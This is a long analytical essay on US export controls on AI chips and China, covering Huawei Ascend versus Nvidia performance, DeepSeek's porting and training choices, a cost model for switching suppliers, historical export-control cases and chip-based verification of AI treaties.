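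Chinese developers have particular reason to want portable code, because China has no single replacement for CUDA. The Chinese GPU designer Moore Threads has its own software, MUSA, and Cambricon and Alibaba design their own chips. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* warns that developers may have to support several systems. A company that has rewritten its kernels for Huawei's chips may have to redo much of that work for Cambricon's.

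### DeepSeek V4 on Ascend

DeepSeek spent months rewriting its core code for CANN, according to The Next Web, and Brookings describes its V4 model as optimised for Ascend. This work mainly concerns running the model rather than training it. As Bresnick reported, DeepSeek was still training its models on American hardware two months after V4 came out.

Training is harder to move because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a run on 10,000 chips will have a failure about every four hours, and any failure can stop the whole run. If recovery takes two hours, the developer loses nearly a third of its time; if it takes ten minutes, about 4%. When a chip fails while serving users, the company can send their requests to another group of chips.

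Huawei says its Ascend 950 cloud service can recover from a failure within ten minutes and keep a training run going for 40 days (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026). According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on an earlier generation of Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

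Other developers have trained on Chinese chips. Ant Group used Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips for its Ling model, and Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips to continue training an existing model, according to Hugging Face. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training that updated all the parameters of V4 models on a linked Ascend system. Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and usually takes much less compute than that initial training. These cases make Ascend a plausible training chip, but they are not evidence that DeepSeek could have trained V4 on it from the start.

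The results for running models are much better. Zuo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix and compared their results with the speeds that DeepSeek had reported for its own service on H800s:

| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a user's prompt | 6,688 | 4,026 |
| Writing the answer | 1,943 | 1,850 |

To get these speeds, Huawei's engineers wrote new kernels and spread the model over hundreds of processor dies. They also converted the model to 8-bit whole numbers, because the 910C cannot calculate directly in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek had used. They found little loss of accuracy on 16 tests. The comparison favours Huawei, because DeepSeek measured a working service with real users. DeepSeek's researchers had found the 910C only 60% as fast as an H100. Both results can be right, since a model's speed depends heavily on how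 much work engineers have put into the software.

### When a company switches

A company should switch to Chinese chips when the expected loss from a future cut-off exceeds the cost of moving:

p × L > S + F

p is the chance of a cut-off while the company uses the chips, and L is what a cut-off would cost it. S is the cost of porting its software, and F is the value of the performance it loses by using slower chips.

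Suppose a company plans for three years at a time, and a cut-off would cost it $150 million. Moving would cost $90 million over those three years, with $30 million for porting and $20 million a year for slower chips. The company should move if it thinks a cut-off within three years is more than 60% likely.

Each policy reversal changes that estimate. Suppose the company at first expects a cut-off in one year out of ten, and gives this belief the same weight as ten years of experience. Then, in three of the four years from 2022 to 2025 (2022, 2023 and 2025), it sees the United States restrict chips that Chinese companies had been buying. Its new estimate is (1 + 3) ÷ (10 + 4), or a 29% chance of a cut-off each year.

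| What the company has seen | Chance of a cut-off each year | Chance within three years | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions yet | 10% | 27% | $41 million |
| Restrictions in three years out of four | 29% | 64% | $95 million |
| Two more years without a new restriction | 25% | 58% | $87 million |

The company stays with Nvidia in the first row and moves in the second. In the third row, its decision depends on whether it has already moved. If it is still using Nvidia's chips, it should stay, because the expected loss is now just below the $90 million cost of moving.

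If the company has already moved to Chinese chips, it cannot recover the $30 million it spent on porting. Staying with Chinese chips costs $60 million over the next three years. Going back to Nvidia exposes it to an expected loss of $87 million, plus perhaps $10 million to update its old software. On these assumptions, going back would make sense only after about 18 years without a new restriction. A real company would probably give more weight to recent events, and a much better Nvidia chip could lead it to return sooner.

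Porting models to Chinese chips has quickly become easier. SiliconFlow had DeepSeek's R1 running on Ascend chips a couple of weeks after the model's release in January 2025. When DeepSeek released V3.2 later that year, Ascend and Cambricon chips could run it that day.

How much performance a company loses by buying Chinese chips depends on which Nvidia chips it could get instead. The Next Web cites Morgan Stanley figures in which Huawei's Ascend 950 and Cambricon's latest chip produce tokens 50% to 150% faster than Nvidia's H20, so a company choosing among these chips to run a model would lose no speed by buying Chinese. A developer that can rent Nvidia's B300s abroad would lose a lot of performance by training on Chinese chips instead. The same company may therefore have good reason to run its models on Huawei's chips and train them on Nvidia's.

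### How DeepSeek V3 worked around slow links

In 2024, DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on about 2,000 H800s. It designed the model and its software to minimize the time lost to the chip's slow links.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It is a "mixture of experts", in which a small router sends each token to eight of 256 specialised parts called experts. This cuts the calculation per token to about an eighteenth of what a conventional model of the same size would need. But the experts are on different chips, so the chips must constantly send tokens to one another, and the H800 is weak at transferring data between chips.

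DeepSeek hid much of the delay by working on two small batches at once. While the data for one batch travels between chips, the chips process the other. If each batch needs 10 milliseconds of calculation and 10 of communication, a chip that does these in turn takes 20 milliseconds per batch. Overlapping them perfectly reduces the average to 10. Doubling the speed of the links without any overlap would reduce it only to 15.

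DeepSeek's technical report also describes sending each token to experts on at most four servers and reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. This required low-level programming specific to Nvidia's hardware, so one of the best-known Chinese responses to the controls made DeepSeek's training code more dependent on Nvidia.

The broader ideas are useful on any chip. One DeepSeek method cuts the memory that a model needs during a conversation by up to 93.3%, according to Zuo and colleagues, and would help even developers with unlimited H100s. Hugging Face thinks that scarcity probably encouraged such work. It also quotes Jerry Tworek, a research lead at OpenAI, who said that a training method published by DeepSeek had sped up research at most American laboratories.

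### Whether the controls pushed China towards open models

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a wider effect on Chinese developers. They counted "forks", copies programmers make of other people's projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, in the five weeks before and after four American policy events. Three were export-control rules from October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The other was the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking.

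For language-model projects, forks (copies) associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the rules that restricted chips.

This is a correlation, and it is hard to interpret because the study inferred each programmer's country from the time of day. It counted forks made before 18:00 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, so the "Chinese" group would include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. That group also covers 18 hours of the day, while the "American" group covers six. A worldwide rise spread evenly over the day would therefore look three times as large in the Chinese group as in the American one, although the measured rise was twelve times as large.

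Other events may explain part of the rise. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, and programmers have reason to copy code from a popular new model regardless of US export rules. The week before the October 2022 rule probably overlapped with China's National Day holiday, when Chinese activity would have been low. The study also compares language-model projects with other software, which should remove some effects of holidays but not the effects of new models.

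The study also found that Chinese research moved towards efficiency after the 2022 controls. Chinese researchers published more papers than American ones on compressing models, running them with less compute and using them on small devices. But the study measures this shift by subtracting the number of American papers from the number of Chinese ones, and that difference could grow simply because Chinese researchers published more AI papers of every kind. The Chinese government had also promoted open-source software before the controls. The findings are consistent with the controls having some effect, but cannot establish how large it was.

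### Open-weight models as a shared layer

Jin and colleagues also found strong evidence against a full separation. Researchers in China and the United States mention Chinese open models in their papers at similar rates, and Chinese programmers widely use American open models. Company researchers slightly prefer models from their own country but use models from both countries.

American patents are an exception, as they often mention American models but almost never DeepSeek or Alibaba's open Qwen models. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use Chinese models more than they admit in legal documents. That is plausible because the same models often appear in research by American companies, but the patents are not enough to confirm it.

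An open-weight model can run on either country's chips because its parameters are only numbers, but a developer needs software that can read them and carry out the right calculations on the chosen chip. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a smaller version of DeepSeek V4 on four AMD MI250s, the chip that the US government told AMD in 2022 to stop selling to China. The system produced about 89 tokens a second for one user and 1,327 in total for 64 users.

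That model has 284 billion parameters, stored mostly in 4-bit and 8-bit formats that the MI250 cannot calculate with directly, so the software has to convert them first. DeepSeek's V3.1 also uses an 8-bit format, one intended for the next generation of Chinese chips. The choice of format can make a model faster on one country's chips, but it does not prevent the model from running on the other's.

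Closed models have separated more than open ones. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so most Chinese companies rely on Chinese models. American companies can choose between closed American models and open models from either country.

### Chinese chips and models in other countries

Huawei has so far exported few AI chips. It was exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Malaysia was considering the 910C for its national AI programme (Lockwood, *ascend 910*). But in September 2026 Huawei put off a full international launch because it could not meet demand in China, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

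Huawei has instead begun to rent its chips to foreign customers. On 30 November 2026 it opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers outside China, two months after the Chinese launch. Earlier that month, Huawei and several partners had started a data centre for foreign customers in a southern Chinese port city, at a cost of 1 billion yuan ($150 million), according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). If half the money went on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes, the data centre would have about 3,750 chips. Together they would do 8-bit calculations about as fast as 1,900 H100s.

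A foreign company can try such a service without buying hardware or taking chips from Huawei's Chinese customers. It can also leave more easily than a company that has built its own data centre around Ascend. But some customers may not want to send sensitive data to China, and BIS's warning about using Ascend chips may deter others.

Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese chips. By October 2025 developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, according to Hugging Face. It also cites an American venture capitalist who says many US start-ups build on Chinese open models. Price is part of the attraction. Brookings cites estimates that Chinese models cost about a sixth as much per token as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

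A company in Malaysia or Egypt can download one of these Chinese models and run it on Nvidia chips with American software. Choosing the Chinese model creates no demand for Huawei's hardware and may give the company another reason to buy Nvidia's.

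## Delay or separate development: the arguments tested

Critics of the controls often claim that they turned one technology industry into two. The Cipher Brief, a news site on national security, describes the Chinese one as "totally independent of Western influence". DeepSeek trained its best-known models on Nvidia chips, so that version of the claim is wrong. A more careful version has four premises:

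- Without the controls, Chinese companies would have gone on buying American chips.
- The controls made Chinese alternatives good enough to use.
- Those alternatives are incompatible with American technology.
- China would keep them even if the controls ended.

If Chinese companies would have dropped Nvidia anyway, there may be a split, but the controls did not cause it. If Chinese chips can easily replace American ones, China has its own suppliers but not its own kind of technology. If China would go back to American chips, the controls have only delayed it. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only 41% sure that all four are true.

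### Whether China would have kept buying

Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before October 2022, so Chinese companies were clearly content to buy from it, but their government wanted to rely less on foreign suppliers. It set up the Big Fund in 2014, and in May 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for China to make 40% of its core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Huawei and Alibaba had both announced AI chips by the end of 2019.

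Beijing might therefore have eventually pushed Nvidia out even without US export controls. It had done something similar with high-speed trains. Foreign companies such as Siemens and Kawasaki supplied the first trains in the 2000s, and within about ten years Chinese companies were building nearly all the new ones. In DNA sequencing, BGI bought its alternative to Illumina in 2013.

But the chip policy had achieved much less. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made only about 16% of the chips the country used in 2020. The foreign train makers had shared their designs in return for orders, which Nvidia had no need to do. In 2019, Chinese cloud companies could have bought more Chinese AI chips but mostly chose Nvidia's.

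The answer also depends on when the controls began. In April 2018 the United States banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a sanctions settlement. ZTE stopped its main business within weeks, and survived because the Trump administration lifted the ban in July. Huawei's listing followed in 2019. Anyone who dates the controls from October 2022 will mistake China's reaction to the ZTE ban and Huawei's listing for a policy it would have followed anyway. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that China is putting more than $150 billion of state money into chips between 2014 and 2030, but that period includes years before and after every American measure, so the total doesn't show how much of the spending is a reaction to them.

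Beijing already wanted Chinese chips before any of these controls, as Made in China 2025 and the first chip fund show. Companies became willing to use them mainly because of American restrictions, and later because Beijing ordered it.

### Whether the controls made Chinese chips viable

The controls raised demand for Chinese chips but held down their supply. Huawei gained customers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best products, and their orders paid for better chips and software. But the United States also stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips and kept SMIC from buying EUV machines. If Washington had restricted only finished AI chips, Huawei would have gained the same customers and could have had TSMC make the chips for them.

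McGuire thinks the limits on supply matter more. He calculated that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. Some of Huawei's early success also came from dies it obtained from TSMC despite the controls.

However, a chip can be useful without matching Nvidia's, and customers already run leading Chinese models on Huawei's chips. It is less clear how many Huawei would sell if Nvidia could compete freely. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel, which face no such controls on their supplies, had narrowed Nvidia's lead in performance, but not by enough to cause a major market shift. They also found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips had doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a competitor would have to improve by 62% a year to avoid falling further behind.

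In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) cites a game-theory model in which very strict controls speed up innovation in the target country, while very loose ones allow constant evasion. American policy had some of both faults. It changed often enough to make Nvidia an unreliable supplier, yet smugglers could still bring in hundreds of thousands of chips. The limits on chipmaking machines did more to hold Huawei back, and they fit the premise worst of any part of the policy.

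### Whether products and methods are incompatible

Two products are compatible if a buyer can replace one with the other without changing much else. By that standard, compatibility varies widely between technologies:

| Product | What a buyer must change to switch to a Chinese version |
|---|---|
| Open-weight AI model | The model itself, but usually not the chips |
| AI chip for running a common model | The serving software and sometimes the number format |
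| AI chip for training a new model | Hand-written low-level code, communication between chips and recovery from failures |
| Cooler for a quantum computer | Almost nothing, if it is the Hangzhou model |
| DNA sequencer | Chemicals and other supplies, but not the analysis software |

Chinese and American technology comes close to being incompatible only in AI training, and Huawei is reducing that difference by supporting Nvidia's style of programming. There is a good argument that separate supply weakens American influence even when the products are interchangeable, because once a laboratory in Hefei has a working Chinese refrigerator, Washington can no longer threaten to withhold an American one. But this does not show that China's technology is different.

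Research methods have separated even less. If a Chinese team invents a method because it is short of chips, and the method is also useful to people with plenty of chips, American developers will copy it, as they did with DeepSeek's work. If it is useful only to people short of chips, the Chinese team will probably drop it once the shortage ends. Either way, the two countries don't end up with permanently different methods.

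Differences in hardware may last longer, because they depend on which factories a country has. Huawei's stacked chips are a response to the lack of EUV machines. But Qualcomm, an American chip designer, will reportedly license Huawei's patents on stacking, so even this technique may not remain exclusive to China.

The Cipher Brief reports that American companies spend heavily to build the most capable models, while Chinese companies concentrate on cheaper, less capable ones. James Sanders of CNAS told the site that reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power each year. A company with few chips can therefore reach the same level later than the leaders, which is delay rather than separate development.

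### Whether buyers would return

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards in 2026, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is weak enough to comply with American export rules. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, reports that Chinese companies ordered more than six million in total, while Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027.

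The buyers planned to use the cards mainly to run models, which is what Chinese chips do best. They had avoided a similar card, the RTX 6000D, a year earlier because they thought it too expensive for its performance. Nvidia has since stopped making that card, and its price in China has doubled.

The orders probably exaggerate demand. Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of them, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). A company that wants 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has reason to ask for a million. If every buyer did this, orders for six million cards would represent real demand for 600,000.

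Prices are harder to exaggerate. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a person familiar with the market as saying that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October. That was about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Part of each price pays middlemen for taking legal risks, but buyers would not pay this much if Chinese chips met all their needs.

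The shortage makes it hard to tell whether companies would go back to Nvidia or just add its chips to Huawei's. A company that needs 100,000 chips and can get only 40,000 from Huawei will look for the other 60,000 elsewhere, even if it prefers Huawei's. Its purchases would reveal its preference only if both suppliers had enough chips to fill the whole order.

### What the blocked H200 sales can show

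The H200 provides a partial natural experiment, in which one cause changes while the others stay roughly the same. In January 2026 the United States began to consider H200 sales to China that it had previously refused. If American controls had been the only obstacle, sales should have recovered quickly, but hardly any of the chips had reached China by July, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

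When Washington relaxed its restriction, Beijing imposed one of its own. This is the best evidence that the separation could outlast the American controls, but four things limit what anyone can conclude from it.

Washington still controlled the exports. It required a licence for each sale, capped the volume, took a 25% cut and could reverse the policy. China might respond differently if Washington ended the controls permanently.

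The H200 was also an older chip. Beijing might have accepted a Blackwell chip that Huawei could not hope to match for years.

The Chinese government made the choice, not Chinese companies, and it could reverse its decision in a day. A company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips needs months to go back. If separation depends mainly on import permits, it is less firmly established than it appears from Huawei's sales.

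Finally, the experiment lasted less than a year. AsiaOne reported that Nvidia stopped shipping in November without giving a reason. The lack of sales since then is therefore not evidence about Chinese demand.

McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China's refusal of the weaker H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Washington then offered the much better H200, and Beijing kept most of those out too. That counts against his explanation, although Beijing may still have been holding out for Blackwell chips. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology whom Brookings quotes, has an explanation that fits better. He argues that large H200 purchases could have slowed the adoption of Chinese chips and made China dependent again on a supplier that Washington kept restricting.

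### Whether other countries have to choose

Other countries can already combine Chinese models with American chips. They have much less choice of chips, because China exports so few. McGuire found no evidence of any large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. In 2025 the United States planned to sell the United Arab Emirates 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. He calculated that these chips had half as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year.

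Political pressure has forced some companies to choose between American and Chinese technology. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. Under American pressure, it agreed to remove the equipment and sold the shares, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 could have kept using both countries' products, but it would have risked losing access to American chips.

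More countries may face this choice. Brookings warns against keeping Chinese AI models out of American and foreign markets and against stopping allied companies from buying Chinese memory chips, both ideas under discussion in Washington in June 2026. It also cites the technology writer Timothy B. Lee, who warned that the countries facing limits under the AI Diffusion Rule would gradually turn to China for chips. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, so his prediction was not tested. Chatham House suggests that American allies and other middle powers could instead spread their digital infrastructure among like-minded states.

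### Four earlier export controls

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated an embargo on exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Soviet engineers had designed good computers, but in the late 1960s their government decided to copy IBM's System/360, partly to use the software already written for it. The first copies appeared about eight years after IBM announced the original. In the 1980s Western analysts often put the Soviet lag in computing at around ten years, and after 1991 Russian buyers turned to Western machines. The embargo therefore contributed to a long delay but not to separate development. China is in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was, because it has the world's largest electronics industry, with demanding commercial customers, and can withhold rare earths that American companies need.

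American satellite rules had a different result. In 1999, after reports that two American companies had helped China improve its rockets, the United States began controlling commercial satellites and their parts as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The French manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by selling "ITAR-free" satellites without the controlled American parts, and China launched several of them. American manufacturers lost market share, though a slump in the telecoms industry also hurt them.

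Thales Alenia Space dropped the ITAR-free line in 2013, after learning that an American supplier had misclassified some components. The United States returned most commercial satellites to ordinary export controls in 2014, but European governments kept funding replacements for American parts. European companies already had most of the skills to make those parts, whereas so far only ASML can make a commercial EUV machine.

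In 2015 the United States refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest. The next year China introduced a faster one, Sunway TaihuLight, with 40,960 processors designed in China. Chinese engineers had been working on that processor family for years, so the ban did not create it. But Tianhe-2's operators also replaced Intel's accelerators with Chinese ones, and China's leading state supercomputers did not return to American processors. A supercomputer needs only tens of thousands of chips, and its expert users can write special software for them. Chinese AI companies, which need millions of chips and prefer standard software, kept buying from Nvidia for another seven years.

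Britain restricted exports of textile machinery from the late eighteenth century until 1843. It also tried to stop skilled workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and helped build a successful mill there. American engineers later developed their own machines. After Britain lifted the restrictions, its manufacturers sold machines across Europe and Asia, while a tariff helped American makers keep much of their home market. No engineer could memorize the essential designs of an EUV machine the way Slater could memorize those of textile machines.

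In these cases, customers stayed with the new suppliers when those suppliers could already make a good product or had government protection. Huawei has that protection, and its chips are already good enough for running models, though less so for training them.

### Who argues what, and why

McGuire believes that the American lead in computing power is growing and that the controls should stay. He worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, so he has a personal stake in the controls' success. His argument depends on China remaining unable to make or buy better chipmaking machines.

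Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 and returned later that month, argues that the controls deprive the United States of its influence over Chinese developers. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had a clear financial interest, as the $35 billion of orders in October shows.

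Triolo, who works for a consultancy that advises companies on China, and Kyle Chan, a China analyst at Brookings, make a similar argument about lost leverage. In 2025 Chan warned that American chipmakers might soon be unable to return to the Chinese market, and in June 2026 Brookings said that this had happened. Brookings discloses that its donors include Google, which designs its own AI chips, and says that donations do not influence its findings.

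Brookings weakens its argument that Chinese companies do not need American chips by also saying that they would be "delighted" to have more. If they want the chips that much, the United States still has some leverage over the companies, if not over their government. Brookings also considers the use of rented chips abroad too small to show real dependence. Yet ByteDance and Alibaba trained models on such chips, and Moonshot expects its major releases to take twice as long without them.

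Others accept that China will become self-sufficient but still support the controls. Sanders told The Cipher Brief that China would probably build a complete AI chip industry, but that the United States should not help it compete in the meantime. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, agrees that the controls buy time. He concedes that a self-sufficient China would be more likely to surprise the United States, but he doubts that Washington could ever have kept China dependent.

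Rasser also expects the process to be slow. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Rasser thinks that goal might be possible for simpler components, but not for the most advanced chips.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Lee wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule seemed designed for a world in which transformative AI arrives within three to five years. Suppose the controls keep China well behind until 2032 and then leave it with a chip industry that Washington cannot influence. That could be worthwhile for the United States if AI changes the balance of power in 2029, but if the change comes in 2040, Washington will have given up its influence too early.

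The two sides also disagree about what dependence is worth. A supplier can influence a customer by threatening to cut it off, but each actual cut-off gives the customer more reason to leave. Huang and Triolo want to preserve that influence by selling. McGuire thinks the computing power is too valuable to sell, and Rasser thinks the influence was always going to disappear.

### What a split would do to agreements on AI

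Governments may one day want to limit the training of very powerful AI models by treaty. Each would need a way to check that the others were complying, and several proposals for doing this rely on how few companies can make advanced chips.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would inspect how each country regulated AI, and only countries that passed could import large numbers of the most advanced chips. Countries could not escape the rules for long by stockpiling, because at the rate of progress that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the best chip from three years ago has less than a quarter of the speed of today's best.

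The chips could also help with enforcement. Ansari reviewed 20 ways hardware might do this. For example, a meter on the chip could count its operations, or the chip could slow to 1% of its normal speed if its owner failed to renew a licence. The United States could require Nvidia to build in such features, which would then reach every country that bought its chips, but it could not require Huawei to do the same.

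Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and relied on meters in American chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C, running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, performs about 300 trillion operations a second, or 2.6 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A Chinese developer could break the limit in that time with about 39,000 of these chips, none of which would have an American meter. That is equal to 7% of the AI chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026.

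The meters do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to put enough into use. If the companies began now, the system would be ready between 2032 and 2034, when China will probably make far more chips than it does today. Ansari calls this a closing window because the plan works only while a few countries control advanced chipmaking.

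Belfield recognised the risk that countries would build their own chip industries, but wrote in 2024 that this was "years if not decades away". He may still be right about total computing power, since Huawei produces less than 4% as much as Nvidia. A more immediate problem is that his plan would reward countries for complying by letting them buy advanced chips, and in 2026 Beijing rejected most of the H200s it could have bought without signing any treaty.

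Other methods work no matter who made the chips. Inspectors can visit data centres, measure their electricity use or look for their heat from satellites. The 39,000 Ascend chips in the example would fill about 100 of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems and use about 56 megawatts, more than twice as much as Nvidia's newest chips would need for the same work, so inefficient chips are easier to detect. But inspectors cannot tell AI training from weather forecasting by electricity use alone, so they would need other evidence.

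Governments have verified agreements without sharing any technology. Belfield notes that the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence to check their arms control agreements of the early 1970s. China could also put meters in its own chips, but other countries would have to trust that Huawei and SMIC had not built in a way to bypass them. Ansari considers a hidden bypass of this kind a more serious threat than tampering with individual chips, because it could affect an entire production run.

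Attempts to control chips remotely could also widen the split. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets a foreign government switch the chips off. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about location tracking and hidden controls. If Washington requires enforcement features in American chips without Beijing's agreement, Chinese companies will have another reason to buy from Huawei.
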